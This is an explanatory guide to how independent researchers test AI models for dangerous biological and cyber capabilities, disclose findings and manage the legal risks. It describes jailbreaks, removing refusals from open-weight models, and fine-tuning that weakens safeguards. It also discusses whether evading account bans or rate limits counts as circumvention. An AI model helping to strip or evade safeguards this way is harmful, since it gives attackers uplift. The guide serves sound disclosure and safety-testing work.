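# How independent researchers can report dangerous capabilities in AI models

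## What independent researchers find and why it is hard to report

Large AI models can answer technical questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and some of those answers could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Developers test for this before they release a model, sometimes with contractors and government institutes. University scientists, hobbyists, small security firms and non-profit organisations also test models independently.

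A *dangerous capability* is an AI model's ability to substantially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mount a serious cyberattack. An *independent researcher* tests a model without being employed or contracted by its developer or a government. A *capability report* is a message in which an independent researcher tells the developer, a government or an intermediary about a dangerous capability they have found.

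Software security has a long-established routine for outsiders who find a flaw, and proposals for AI tend to start from it. The routine assumes that somebody can repair the flaw. But nobody can repair a flaw in the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and this causes much of the difficulty in reporting.

### Who looks, and what they can test

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* sorts testers by their relationship to the developer. First-party testers are its own staff, second-party testers work for it under contract, and third-party testers have no contract with it. The difference between second-party and third-party testers matters because a contract can prevent testers from disclosing what they find. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company and later described his alarm to the New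 York Times. A confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the product, according to La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*. He also thought the safeguards the company added after his tests were too weak, but readers have no way to check this. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the Times his own chatbot conversations, and the newspaper could name the product, ChatGPT.

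What a tester can establish depends on the kind of test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. Automated tests give a model large numbers of multiple-choice questions, open-ended prompts or multi-step computer tasks, with little supervision. In expert red-teaming, a specialist plays the adversary and tries to draw out risky abilities. *Uplift* tests measure how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the next best resource, such as the internet. The testers compare the results of a group that has the model with those of a control group that does not.

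Almost anyone can test a chatbot by asking it a set of questions, but a hobbyist will usually be unable to tell a correct answer about virology from a fluent wrong one. Amateurs can check answers about computer security more easily, because they can run an attack program against their own test machine and see whether it works. Academics can judge answers in their own field but may be unable to judge those in a neighbouring one. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Mindgard as helping organisations defend their AI systems. Small firms like Mindgard are practised at getting past safeguards, but judging whether the material behind them would work takes a different skill.

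Specialised non-profits go furthest in testing for dangerous capabilities. SecureBio, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built a test of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the scores: leading human experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices helped by AI models got 28%, and recent models working alone got 55% to 61%. The novices captured only part of what the models could do, so a researcher who reports a model's benchmark score as a danger may overstate the risk. Active Site, another Cambridge non-profit, then ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 people who had little experience of biology. Four participants with AI help completed the core tasks, against five in the group that had only the internet. This was a single trial of models older than those now on sale, and few independent researchers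 could afford to repeat it.

Even well-funded teams see only part of the path from a model's answers to an attack. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step. An attacker must then obtain materials, build and test an agent, and release it, and she says testing the risk from end to end is very hard. Her team and others work from snapshots, and an outsider's finding will normally be a snapshot too, whether it is a score, a set of transcripts, or an expert's opinion that the answers are better than they ought to be.

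### Four findings that reports confuse

People who find something worrying in an AI system tend to describe it with the first word that comes to mind, and that word can refer to any of four different things. The examples below are all about crosswords so that nothing in them is dangerous.

| Finding | What the finder has shown | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | The model substantially helps people with a harmful task | A model lets beginners finish expert crosswords that they cannot finish with a dictionary and a search engine |
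| Jailbreak | An input makes a model give answers that its safeguards should block | A puzzle site sets its chatbot to give hints only, and a player finds a wording that makes it print the solution |
| Software vulnerability | Ordinary program code around the model has an exploitable error | The puzzle site shows one subscriber another subscriber's saved games |
| Incident | Harm has already occurred | A crossword contest withdraws its prize because entrants used the chatbot to cheat |

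Jailbreaks and capabilities are the pair that people most easily confuse, but either can occur without the other. A jailbroken chatbot may give a wrong answer. When Mindgard jailbroke two of the Kimi models made by the Chinese company Moonshot, its researchers did not establish whether the answers about weapons would work, as Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* noted. The jailbreak showed that the safeguards failed, but left open whether the models could give working answers. Conversely, a model that nobody trained to refuse a subject can help with it without being jailbroken.

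The field's terminology does not make reporting easier. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses *flaw* for the broadest category, any condition that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety or security. It defines *hazard* and *vulnerability* in identical words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference it gives is that safety engineers prefer the first term and security professionals the second. A dangerous capability that has hurt nobody is closest to a hazard. But of the twelve reporting systems the paper surveyed, four list only vulnerabilities as in scope and three list only incidents, so a researcher would have to report the capability under the wrong category in seven of them.

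Capability reports are worth keeping separate from incident reports, even where one form accepts both. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) argues that incident reporting starts too late for the worst cases, and that a capability report is valuable because it comes before anyone has been hurt. But its reader has no damage to inspect and must decide how seriously to take a possibility.

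### Hosted and open-weight models

A *hosted model* runs on a company's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The company can watch for misuse, ban accounts and change the safeguards for all users at once. Claude and ChatGPT work this way. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Anyone can download the weights, modify the model and run it on their own or rented computers, and the developer may never learn what they do with it.

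The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places open-weight and hosted models on a scale with several steps between them. At one of these steps, some companies let customers *fine-tune* a hosted model, that is, train it further on their own examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of both an open-weight model, Llama-2, and a hosted one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The company hosting a model can still shut off fine-tuning, which nobody can do for a model that people have already downloaded.

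Removing the safeguards from open-weight models is close to routine. Guerra's team at RAND found that doing so was trivial and cheap for the models it tested, and that these models had capabilities comparable to those of frontier models. CBS News reported that Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", a word for models whose refusals have been removed.

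*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper", and a little further training brings the hidden ability back. On that account, a refusal added late in development hides an ability without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues instead filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never acquires the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such filtering as ten times as effective as later defences against harmful fine-tuning, though it may also reduce useful abilities. Filtering has to happen before release, so it doesn't help someone who finds a problem in weights already published.

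"I jailbroke this open-weight model" is therefore a weak report, because the developer could have guessed it. A stronger report describes what the model can do once the refusals are gone, and compares that with what people could already get elsewhere. OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The result still fell short of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its own "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have added slightly to biological capability. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but it measured what a useful report should measure.

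Few developers seem to do as much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all of the testing practices that the paper proposes, and most met none. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models has so far left out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An outsider may therefore be the first person to closely examine a model that thousands have already downloaded. But some models are far too large for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Adevărul's *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații*, so a hobbyist would have to rent machines or test a smaller model.

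Findings in hosted models are relevant to open ones too. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If that lag holds, a capability reported in a hosted model this autumn could be in a downloadable one by spring.

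### Five steps, and where they fail

*Coordinated disclosure* means first telling the people who can fix a flaw, then publishing it after an agreed delay. For a flaw in a web browser, for example, it works as follows.

1. **Find.** A researcher notices the flaw and collects enough evidence to demonstrate it.
2. **Report privately.** The researcher tells the company that makes the browser. The two agree on an *embargo*, a period in which neither makes the finding public.
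3. **Reproduce.** The company's engineers trigger the flaw on their own machines and judge how serious it is.
4. **Fix.** They write a patch, and an update carries it to browsers that people have already installed.
5. **Publish.** With the patch in place, the researcher describes the flaw openly. Other engineers learn from it, and attackers gain much less than they would have a month earlier.

A dangerous capability in a hosted model fits this process fairly well. Retraining may be slow, but the company can restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime. With published weights, problems start at the second step because no single owner can receive the report. The original developer made the model, a sharing site distributes it, other people have modified it and shared their versions, and companies have built it into products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who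 should be held responsible for a model that someone has modified for harmful purposes. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not by default share reports with other groups, so the finder has to write to each affected party separately.

A finding about an open-weight model is easier to reproduce than one about a hosted model, because everyone can run the same weights. Fixing the problem is harder. A developer can publish a safer version and a sharing site can remove the old one, which hinders casual users, but neither action affects copies people have already downloaded. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter defending open weights partly because openness lets people find and fix vulnerabilities, CBS News reported. That is a fair argument about finding vulnerabilities and fixing them in the next version, but those fixes don't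 change existing copies of the current one.

Without a patch, the embargo has no natural end. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal that drew on interviews with 66 experts, defenders can act in time only if malicious people do not yet know of the capability, or know of it but cannot access a model that has it. Publishing the weights permanently rules out the second condition. Defenders then depend on secrecy, which lasts until someone else runs the same test. A researcher who waits for the developer to announce a fix could wait indefinitely, but publishing at once may show attackers which model to download.

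Delaying publication can still help if the remedy lies outside the model. Microsoft describes a case in which AI tools could redesign protein sequences and the screening of DNA orders had to be improved to catch them. Its researchers worked with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to patch the screening, and held back publication until the patches were in wide use. The embargo had an end point because a different group had something to fix. For many capabilities in open-weight models, this kind of outside fix is the best available substitute for step four, so the people who most need the report may work outside AI.

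### Finder, coordinator, defender

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes three roles in getting a report to the people who can act on it. The *finder* is whoever first identifies the capability, which may be an unaffiliated researcher, a government evaluator or a member of the developer's own staff. The *coordinator* collects reports, *triages* them (sorts them by credibility, severity and urgency) and passes on the serious ones. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University does this for software, and the paper's main proposal is an early-warning office in the US government to do it for AI. *Defenders* are those who can reduce the harm. They include the developer, government agencies responsible for a particular risk, companies that rent out computing power, and DNA-synthesis firms. An AI company can be both finder and defender, but once it has published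 a model's weights it can do much less to reduce the harm, and other defenders have to do more.

Independent researchers are least likely to find the middle role filled. In June 2024, according to the same proposal, the US government had no clear hub for voluntary reports on AI capabilities. Two years later, Longpre and colleagues wrote that even experienced AI researchers struggled to work out where to report a flaw, and that many jailbreaks ended up on social media. Longpre and Appel also describe researchers who report nothing, or who tell one developer but not the other firms with the same problem.

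A researcher who finds a dangerous capability and has no coordinator has to do the coordinator's job alone. They have to confirm that the capability is real without creating a new danger or breaking the law, and work out which defenders could act on it. Then they have to reach those defenders without exposing the details or, where it matters, their own name, and decide when the public should know about a model that will still be in circulation.

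## Checking a finding and writing it up

A researcher who writes that a model "helps with bioweapons" could be making any of four claims. From weakest to strongest, they are that the model answered a question its safeguards should have blocked, that the answer is correct, that the answer gives people more than a search engine would, and that people who use the model get further with the harmful task than people who do not.

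| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a lone researcher can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered | Saved prompt and answer, exact model version, number of attempts | All of it |
| The answer is correct | A specialist's marking or, for computer security, code that works on a test machine | Often in computer security; elsewhere only with a specialist's help |
| It goes beyond a search | The same question put to people with a search engine and to older models | A small version, using harmless questions |
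| It helps people do the task | A randomised comparison with enough participants | Rarely more than a pilot |

### Is the answer correct?

A saved transcript shows that a model answered, but a report should also include the number of attempts it took. Wallace and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on professional-level hacking exercises and estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software for flaws. Someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

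The next step is to have a specialist mark the answer. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes asking two Claude models and four open-weight models a routine question about preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the others all answered. Joshua Quick, the molecular biologist who wrote the question, scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85% and Claude Opus 5 at 75%. One question marked by one person is not enough to rank the models, but the model fees came to $4.59 in total, so a researcher who knows the right specialist can check correctness cheaply on harmless material.

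A researcher without a specialist should make only the first claim. Joe Torres, who helped run the Active Site laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Another AI model may not grade the answers reliably. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that their automated grader needed more rigorous study to establish how well it worked. Pasting a hazardous answer into a hosted model also gives another company a copy.

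### Does it go beyond a search?

Developers often respond to alarming transcripts by saying that the information is already public. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports one such dispute. David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist, said a chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said such outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. A transcript alone cannot settle the dispute, because choosing and ordering the facts may take expertise even when every fact is public.

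A comparison can show whether a model gives an attacker more help than existing tools do. The researcher answers a harmless question using the model, then gives the same question and the same amount of time to someone of similar background who has only a search engine. A specialist marks both answers without knowing which is which. It is also worth putting the question to an older open-weight model. If the older model does equally well, the new one adds little to what an attacker already has.

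If a model can look up the answer to a question, the test only shows that it can search. For one biology test, Wallace and colleagues had specialists write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online. The specialists then introduced errors, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong. Twelve other specialists took the same test to provide a human baseline. For the hacking exercises, the team blocked websites that contained solutions. A lone researcher could do something similar with a few unpublished troubleshooting problems from a colleague's laboratory.

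### Does it help people do the task?

AI models seem to help novices with computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But novices draw out only part of what a model can do, so a researcher who knows little biology may underestimate it. If such a researcher finds no dangerous capability, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

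Laboratory work is harder to study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Active Site trial, which randomly assigned 77 people to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them written procedures. The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus, for which the trial used a harmless stand-in.

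The four people who finished with models made up 5.2% of their group, and the five who finished without them made up 6.6% of theirs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on most other measures. It succeeded more often in four of the five individual tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, where 1 means no effect. The data are therefore consistent with a small disadvantage, no effect or a sizeable benefit, though the model gave about an 86% probability of some benefit.

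Either side of the argument can misquote this trial. It did not show that AI models are useless to novices. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates it saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also did not show that novices with a chatbot can make a virus from nothing, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

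SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice accounted for some of the failures (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In the DNA-assembly task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials. The trial had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong assembly method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

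So the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%, while the original count implied about 21%. But the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed even if they had chosen correctly. Still, the higher figure weakens the common reading of the trial, that a lack of practical skill held novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues also say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

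A repeat of the trial might find more uplift if the advice has improved, but Rodriguez and colleagues still describe such studies as future work. Newer tests mostly measure models working alone. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models 20 decisions taken from real laboratory records and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. Tests with one-sentence hints indicated that the models often had the knowledge but failed to apply it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a similar benchmark of 100 routine tasks. Neither benchmark measures how much further a novice would get with today's models.

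A lone researcher can't fill that gap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the Active Site trial took four people over a year of dedicated work. It also needed approval from an ethics board, and a panel of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security cleared the results for publication.

### What a small test can support

Suppose a researcher recruits 40 volunteers for a harmless practice task and picks 20 at random to use the model. Eight of those 20 finish, as do five of the 20 without it. The success rates are 40% and 25%, a difference of 15 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone tends to move that difference, is:

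√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.146

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 29 points, to either side of the result, so it runs from about −14 to +44 points. The model may have made people slightly worse at the task or much better. This formula is rough for such small groups, but more careful formulas also give a range that includes zero.

The researcher can report the two counts, the difference and the interval, and say that the test was too small to show whether the model helps. It would be misleading to write that the model "raised success by 60%", even though eight is 60% more than five, or that it "gives no uplift". If the true difference were 15 percentage points, a test would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, roughly twice as many as Hong and colleagues had.

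The transcripts from the 40 volunteers are still useful, because they show what the model told them and a specialist can check whether it was right. They may give the researcher good evidence for the second claim in the table, even though a sample of 40 provides almost no evidence about the fourth.

### Testing a model that others can modify

Someone who tests an open-weight model only as released may miss what it could do after further training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of open weights should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make.

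The gpt-oss study of August 2025 shows how far a released model's test score can understate its capabilities. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. Wallace and colleagues then trained away the refusals, added biology training and let the model browse the web. Its score rose above their estimate for human experts, but it still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking results barely changed. The original model had never refused those exercises and mostly failed them for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly.

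Current models have long since overtaken gpt-oss, so the study is now more useful as a method than as a measure of risk. Wallace and colleagues retrained their own model but not the rival open-weight models they compared it with, and they acknowledge that this understated what the rivals could do. A fair comparison would treat all the models the same way, which a small team could easily fail to do.

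A lone researcher should not copy the retraining. It simulated an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and even a cheap imitation could leave the researcher with a more dangerous model than the one they wanted to report. They can get much of the same information more safely by putting harmless stand-in questions to the model as released. Most of the study's biology tests used such questions, and only one of them drew many refusals. The researcher can then say in the report that further training might raise the score.

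### When to stop

Researchers should stop testing when the next answer would make the material more useful to an attacker without making the finding more certain. If a specialist has already confirmed that the model can troubleshoot a harmless procedure, asking it to do the same for a dangerous one mainly produces a dangerous document. If the model gives hazardous details that nobody asked for, researchers should save the record securely and end the session.

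A researcher should not order materials or do laboratory work to see whether a hazardous answer is right, or try an attack on someone else's computer, even if this leaves the claim uncertain. The researcher loses little by stopping early, because a recipient with specialists and secure facilities can take the testing further. Continuing can be risky, since merely holding detailed weapons information may create legal liability.

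### The first message

The first message has to persuade a stranger that the finding deserves attention, and it should do no damage if the wrong person reads it. It needs five things:

- **Model and version.** For open weights, give the exact file name and, if possible, its checksum, a short code that identifies the file. For a hosted model, give the date and time of the test, because the company may change the model without renaming it.
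- **Access route.** Say whether the test used an app, a programming interface or downloaded weights, whether the model could search the web, and whether anyone had modified it.
- **Domain.** "Biology" or "computer security" is enough. The message should not name an organism, a chemical or a target.
- **Evidence level.** State the strongest of the four claims that the evidence supports, and which claims remain untested.
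- **Who else knows.** List colleagues, other companies and journalists, and say whether anything is already online. Defenders need this to judge how much time they have.

A message about an invented model might read:

> I tested Model X, version 2, which I downloaded on 2 November and did not modify. It had no web access. A specialist marked its answers to 12 harmless biology troubleshooting questions and judged nine correct. I have not compared the model with a search engine or tested whether it helps people. Two colleagues know about this, and nothing is online. I have left out the questions and answers. How can I send them securely, and who would read them?

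The researcher should not send the prompts, the model's answers, the wording of any jailbreak or any modified weights until the recipient has offered an encrypted route and named a reader who knows the subject. A general support inbox meets neither condition, since anyone on the support staff may open the message and an automated system may copy it elsewhere. If the recipient asks for everything by ordinary email, the researcher should decline and ask again for a secure route. Wallace and colleagues took similar care in a published paper, describing their retraining only in outline and keeping the modified weights private.

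## Legal risks and protections for the person who reports

A researcher's legal position depends mostly on whose computer runs the model. Researchers who test a hosted model use a company's machines under its contract, so they are subject to contract law and anti-hacking laws. Those who run downloaded weights on their own computer avoid most of that legal risk. Both groups may still hold or send information that terrorism, export or nuclear law restricts.

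The rules described here are mainly from the US and UK. They leave enough unsettled that researchers should talk to a lawyer before starting a test that could make a model produce hazardous details. University staff can ask their institution's lawyers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights organisation, advises security researchers.

### Testing a hosted model

To open an account, a user must accept terms of service, which usually include a policy on forbidden uses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. A company can respond to a breach by closing the account or by suing. A ban is the more likely penalty, because the company can close an account without going to court, whereas to win much in a contract case it would have to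 prove a loss. When the paper was published, companies had already suspended researchers without warning or a chance to appeal.

An academic who loses the account may also have to stop unrelated work that uses the same model. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who choose milder tests, or share results only with close contacts, because they are unsure what a company will tolerate. These observations come from the team's informal discussions, among themselves and with colleagues, so they show that the fear exists but not how common it is.

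The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law in the United States, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Asking a model a forbidden question through one's own account fits neither description well. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access when they enter files, folders or databases that are closed to them, not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose.

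The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the section of its manual on Computer Fraud and Abuse Act charges, bars federal prosecutors from charging someone with exceeding authorised access solely for breaking the terms of a web service that anyone can join. It still allows charges against someone who has one account and enters another person's. A researcher who asks a chatbot about virology is therefore much safer than one who finds a bug that exposes other users' conversations and starts reading them.

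The risk rises once the company tells the researcher to stop. The department treats any access as unauthorised after an operator expressly withdraws permission, for instance in an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter that the person receives and understands. A federal appeals court took a similar view in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a civil case about a firm that kept collecting Facebook data after such a letter. A researcher who receives such a letter, or a ban notice that plainly withdraws permission, should stop testing that service and get advice.

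Companies can also bring CFAA claims, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The department's policy does not restrict companies or state prosecutors, who can bring charges under state hacking laws.

Copyright law may also apply. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the 2024 round, researchers requested an exemption to test generative AI for harmful outputs, but the Librarian refused, according to *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) in the Federal Register.

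It would be easy to mistake that refusal for a ban. In fact the Register advised against an exemption largely because section 1201 did not seem to prohibit the research in the first place. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) takes the researchers' methods one at a time:

- **Opening a new account, even after a ban.** Most district courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even without permission to use them. Hacking the login system itself could be.
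- **Avoiding limits on the number of requests.** Spacing out requests is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it. Switching internet addresses did not appear to be circumvention either, though the Office had little evidence on this.
- **Jailbreak prompts.** The system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, and a safety filter does not work like a lock that opens for the right key.

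The Register added that she was finding only that this conduct fell outside section 1201, not approving any of it. For example, a banned researcher who opens a second account may be safe under copyright law but still give the company good evidence of unauthorised access under the CFAA.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, also disagreed with part of her reading. It agreed that section 1201 would not reach most of the research but thought that certain prompts could count as circumvention. It supported an exemption and accepted academics' statements that the law was discouraging their work. A company could still argue in court that such prompts are circumvention, because the rulemaking decides exemptions and does not settle lawsuits.

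### Testing weights on one's own machine

Most of these risks disappear when the model runs on the researcher's own computer. The researcher has no account to lose and doesn't need an operator's permission. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that supporters of the exemption had named no case in which section 1201 held back research on open models. But many people use open-weight models through a company's servers, which puts them in the same legal position as users of any other hosted model.

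Section 1201 can still apply when a researcher tests a model's hacking ability. Suppose a researcher asks a local model to break into the software of a router they own. The law protects that software even though the researcher owns the router. An existing exemption allows good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, but *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) points out that distributing tools for such research remains unlawful. The researcher may therefore be allowed to run the model's attack script but could still break the law by posting it.

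**Licence terms.** Some open-weight models have licences that allow almost any use, such as Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. Other licences, including Meta's Llama licences, prohibit certain uses, such as weapons. A researcher who breaches a licence can lose the right to use the model, and the developer might then claim breach of contract or copyright infringement. The copyright claim is uncertain because the Copyright Office said that nobody has conclusively determined whether copyright protects generative models.

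**Export controls.** US export law covers unpublished technical information as well as goods. Emailing controlled information abroad counts as an export, and showing it to a foreign national inside the United States generally does too. Controlled information includes how to produce listed pathogens, toxins and chemicals. Published information is largely exempt, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers an answer that a public model would give to anyone who asked.

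Reporting to a foreign developer may violate export controls. If an American finds that a Kimi model gives out a controlled laboratory procedure and emails that procedure to Moonshot in China, the email may be an illegal export. The US has partly solved this problem for computer security by exempting vulnerability disclosure from its controls on technology for "intrusion software". No matching exception covers telling a developer that its model can help with a pathogen.

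**Weapons information.** Under section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, it is a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the person intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. A researcher who sends evidence to a developer in confidence has neither that intent nor that knowledge. Publishing the evidence without either would not break this law, but it could still help an attacker.

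**Nuclear data.** The Atomic Energy Act unusually defines *Restricted Data* by subject. The term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it, and the definition makes no exception for information a private person worked out. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb based on public sources. It dropped the case months later, after similar material appeared elsewhere. Passing on Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends it to be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe it will be. How the Act applies to a chatbot's answers is unsettled. A researcher who gets what looks like weapon-design detail should speak to a lawyer before sending it to a company, especially a foreign one.

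**The UK Computer Misuse Act 1990.** The central offence is knowingly gaining unauthorised access to programs or data on a computer, which does not cover running a model on one's own machine. Section 3A also makes it an offence to supply hacking tools if the supplier intends someone to use them for an offence or believes that someone is likely to. Posting attack code written by a model is therefore riskier than trying it on a private test machine. At the end of 2025 the Act still had no general defence for good-faith research.

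**Section 58 of the UK Terrorism Act 2000** is the law most likely to apply to someone who has only kept a dangerous file. It criminalises collecting, recording or possessing information of a kind likely to be useful to a person preparing an act of terrorism. The prosecution need not prove that the holder had a terrorist purpose, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. A saved transcript that explains how to make a weapon could count as such information, wherever the model ran.

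A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence. Since 2019 the Act has stated that academic research and journalism count, but the list is not exhaustive, so an amateur could argue that safety testing does too. Once the defendant has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The excuse must be objectively reasonable. In *R v G* (2009) the House of Lords rejected the excuse of a prisoner who said he had collected such material to annoy prison staff. An amateur's best evidence would be a dated record, made before the test, of its purpose, its limits and whom they planned to tell.

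### Two researchers compared

Suppose a biologist at an American university tests a hosted model, and a hobbyist in Leeds tests an open-weight model on a home computer. Each starts with harmless laboratory questions, and the model then produces a detailed and apparently dangerous procedure that the tester did not ask for.

| Step | US academic, hosted model | UK hobbyist, open weights |
|---|---|---|
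| Getting access | Opens an account and accepts terms that may forbid the test | Downloads the weights under a licence that may restrict uses |
| Asking questions | May break the terms and lose the account; a federal charge for that alone is contrary to Justice Department policy | Needs nobody's permission to use the computer |
| Getting past refusals | Not circumvention, in the Copyright Office's view, though the company may still object | No operator to object, but the licence may forbid it |
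| Being told to stop | Must stop, because further access may be unauthorised | May lose the licence, but is not entering anyone else's computer |
| Saving the dangerous answer | Usually lawful to possess; nuclear-weapon data needs immediate advice | May commit a section 58 offence without a reasonable excuse |
| Sending it abroad | May need an export licence | May need an export licence, because UK controls also cover electronic transfers of technology |

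The academic is more likely to be penalized, but the penalty will probably be a closed account. The hobbyist can test for months without anyone noticing, but a single saved file creates a risk of prosecution. If they swapped models, the academic would no longer have to worry about losing an account and the hobbyist would have a contract with an operator, but section 58 would apply as before.

Neither of them runs much risk while the questions and answers stay harmless. Legal danger begins at about the point where a careful tester would stop anyway. Leaving the prompts and answers out of the first message also avoids most of the problems in the last row, because the message then contains no technical information to export.

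### What the existing promises cover

The Justice Department's 2022 policy is the strongest protection now in force for American researchers. Under it, federal prosecutors should decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of their users.

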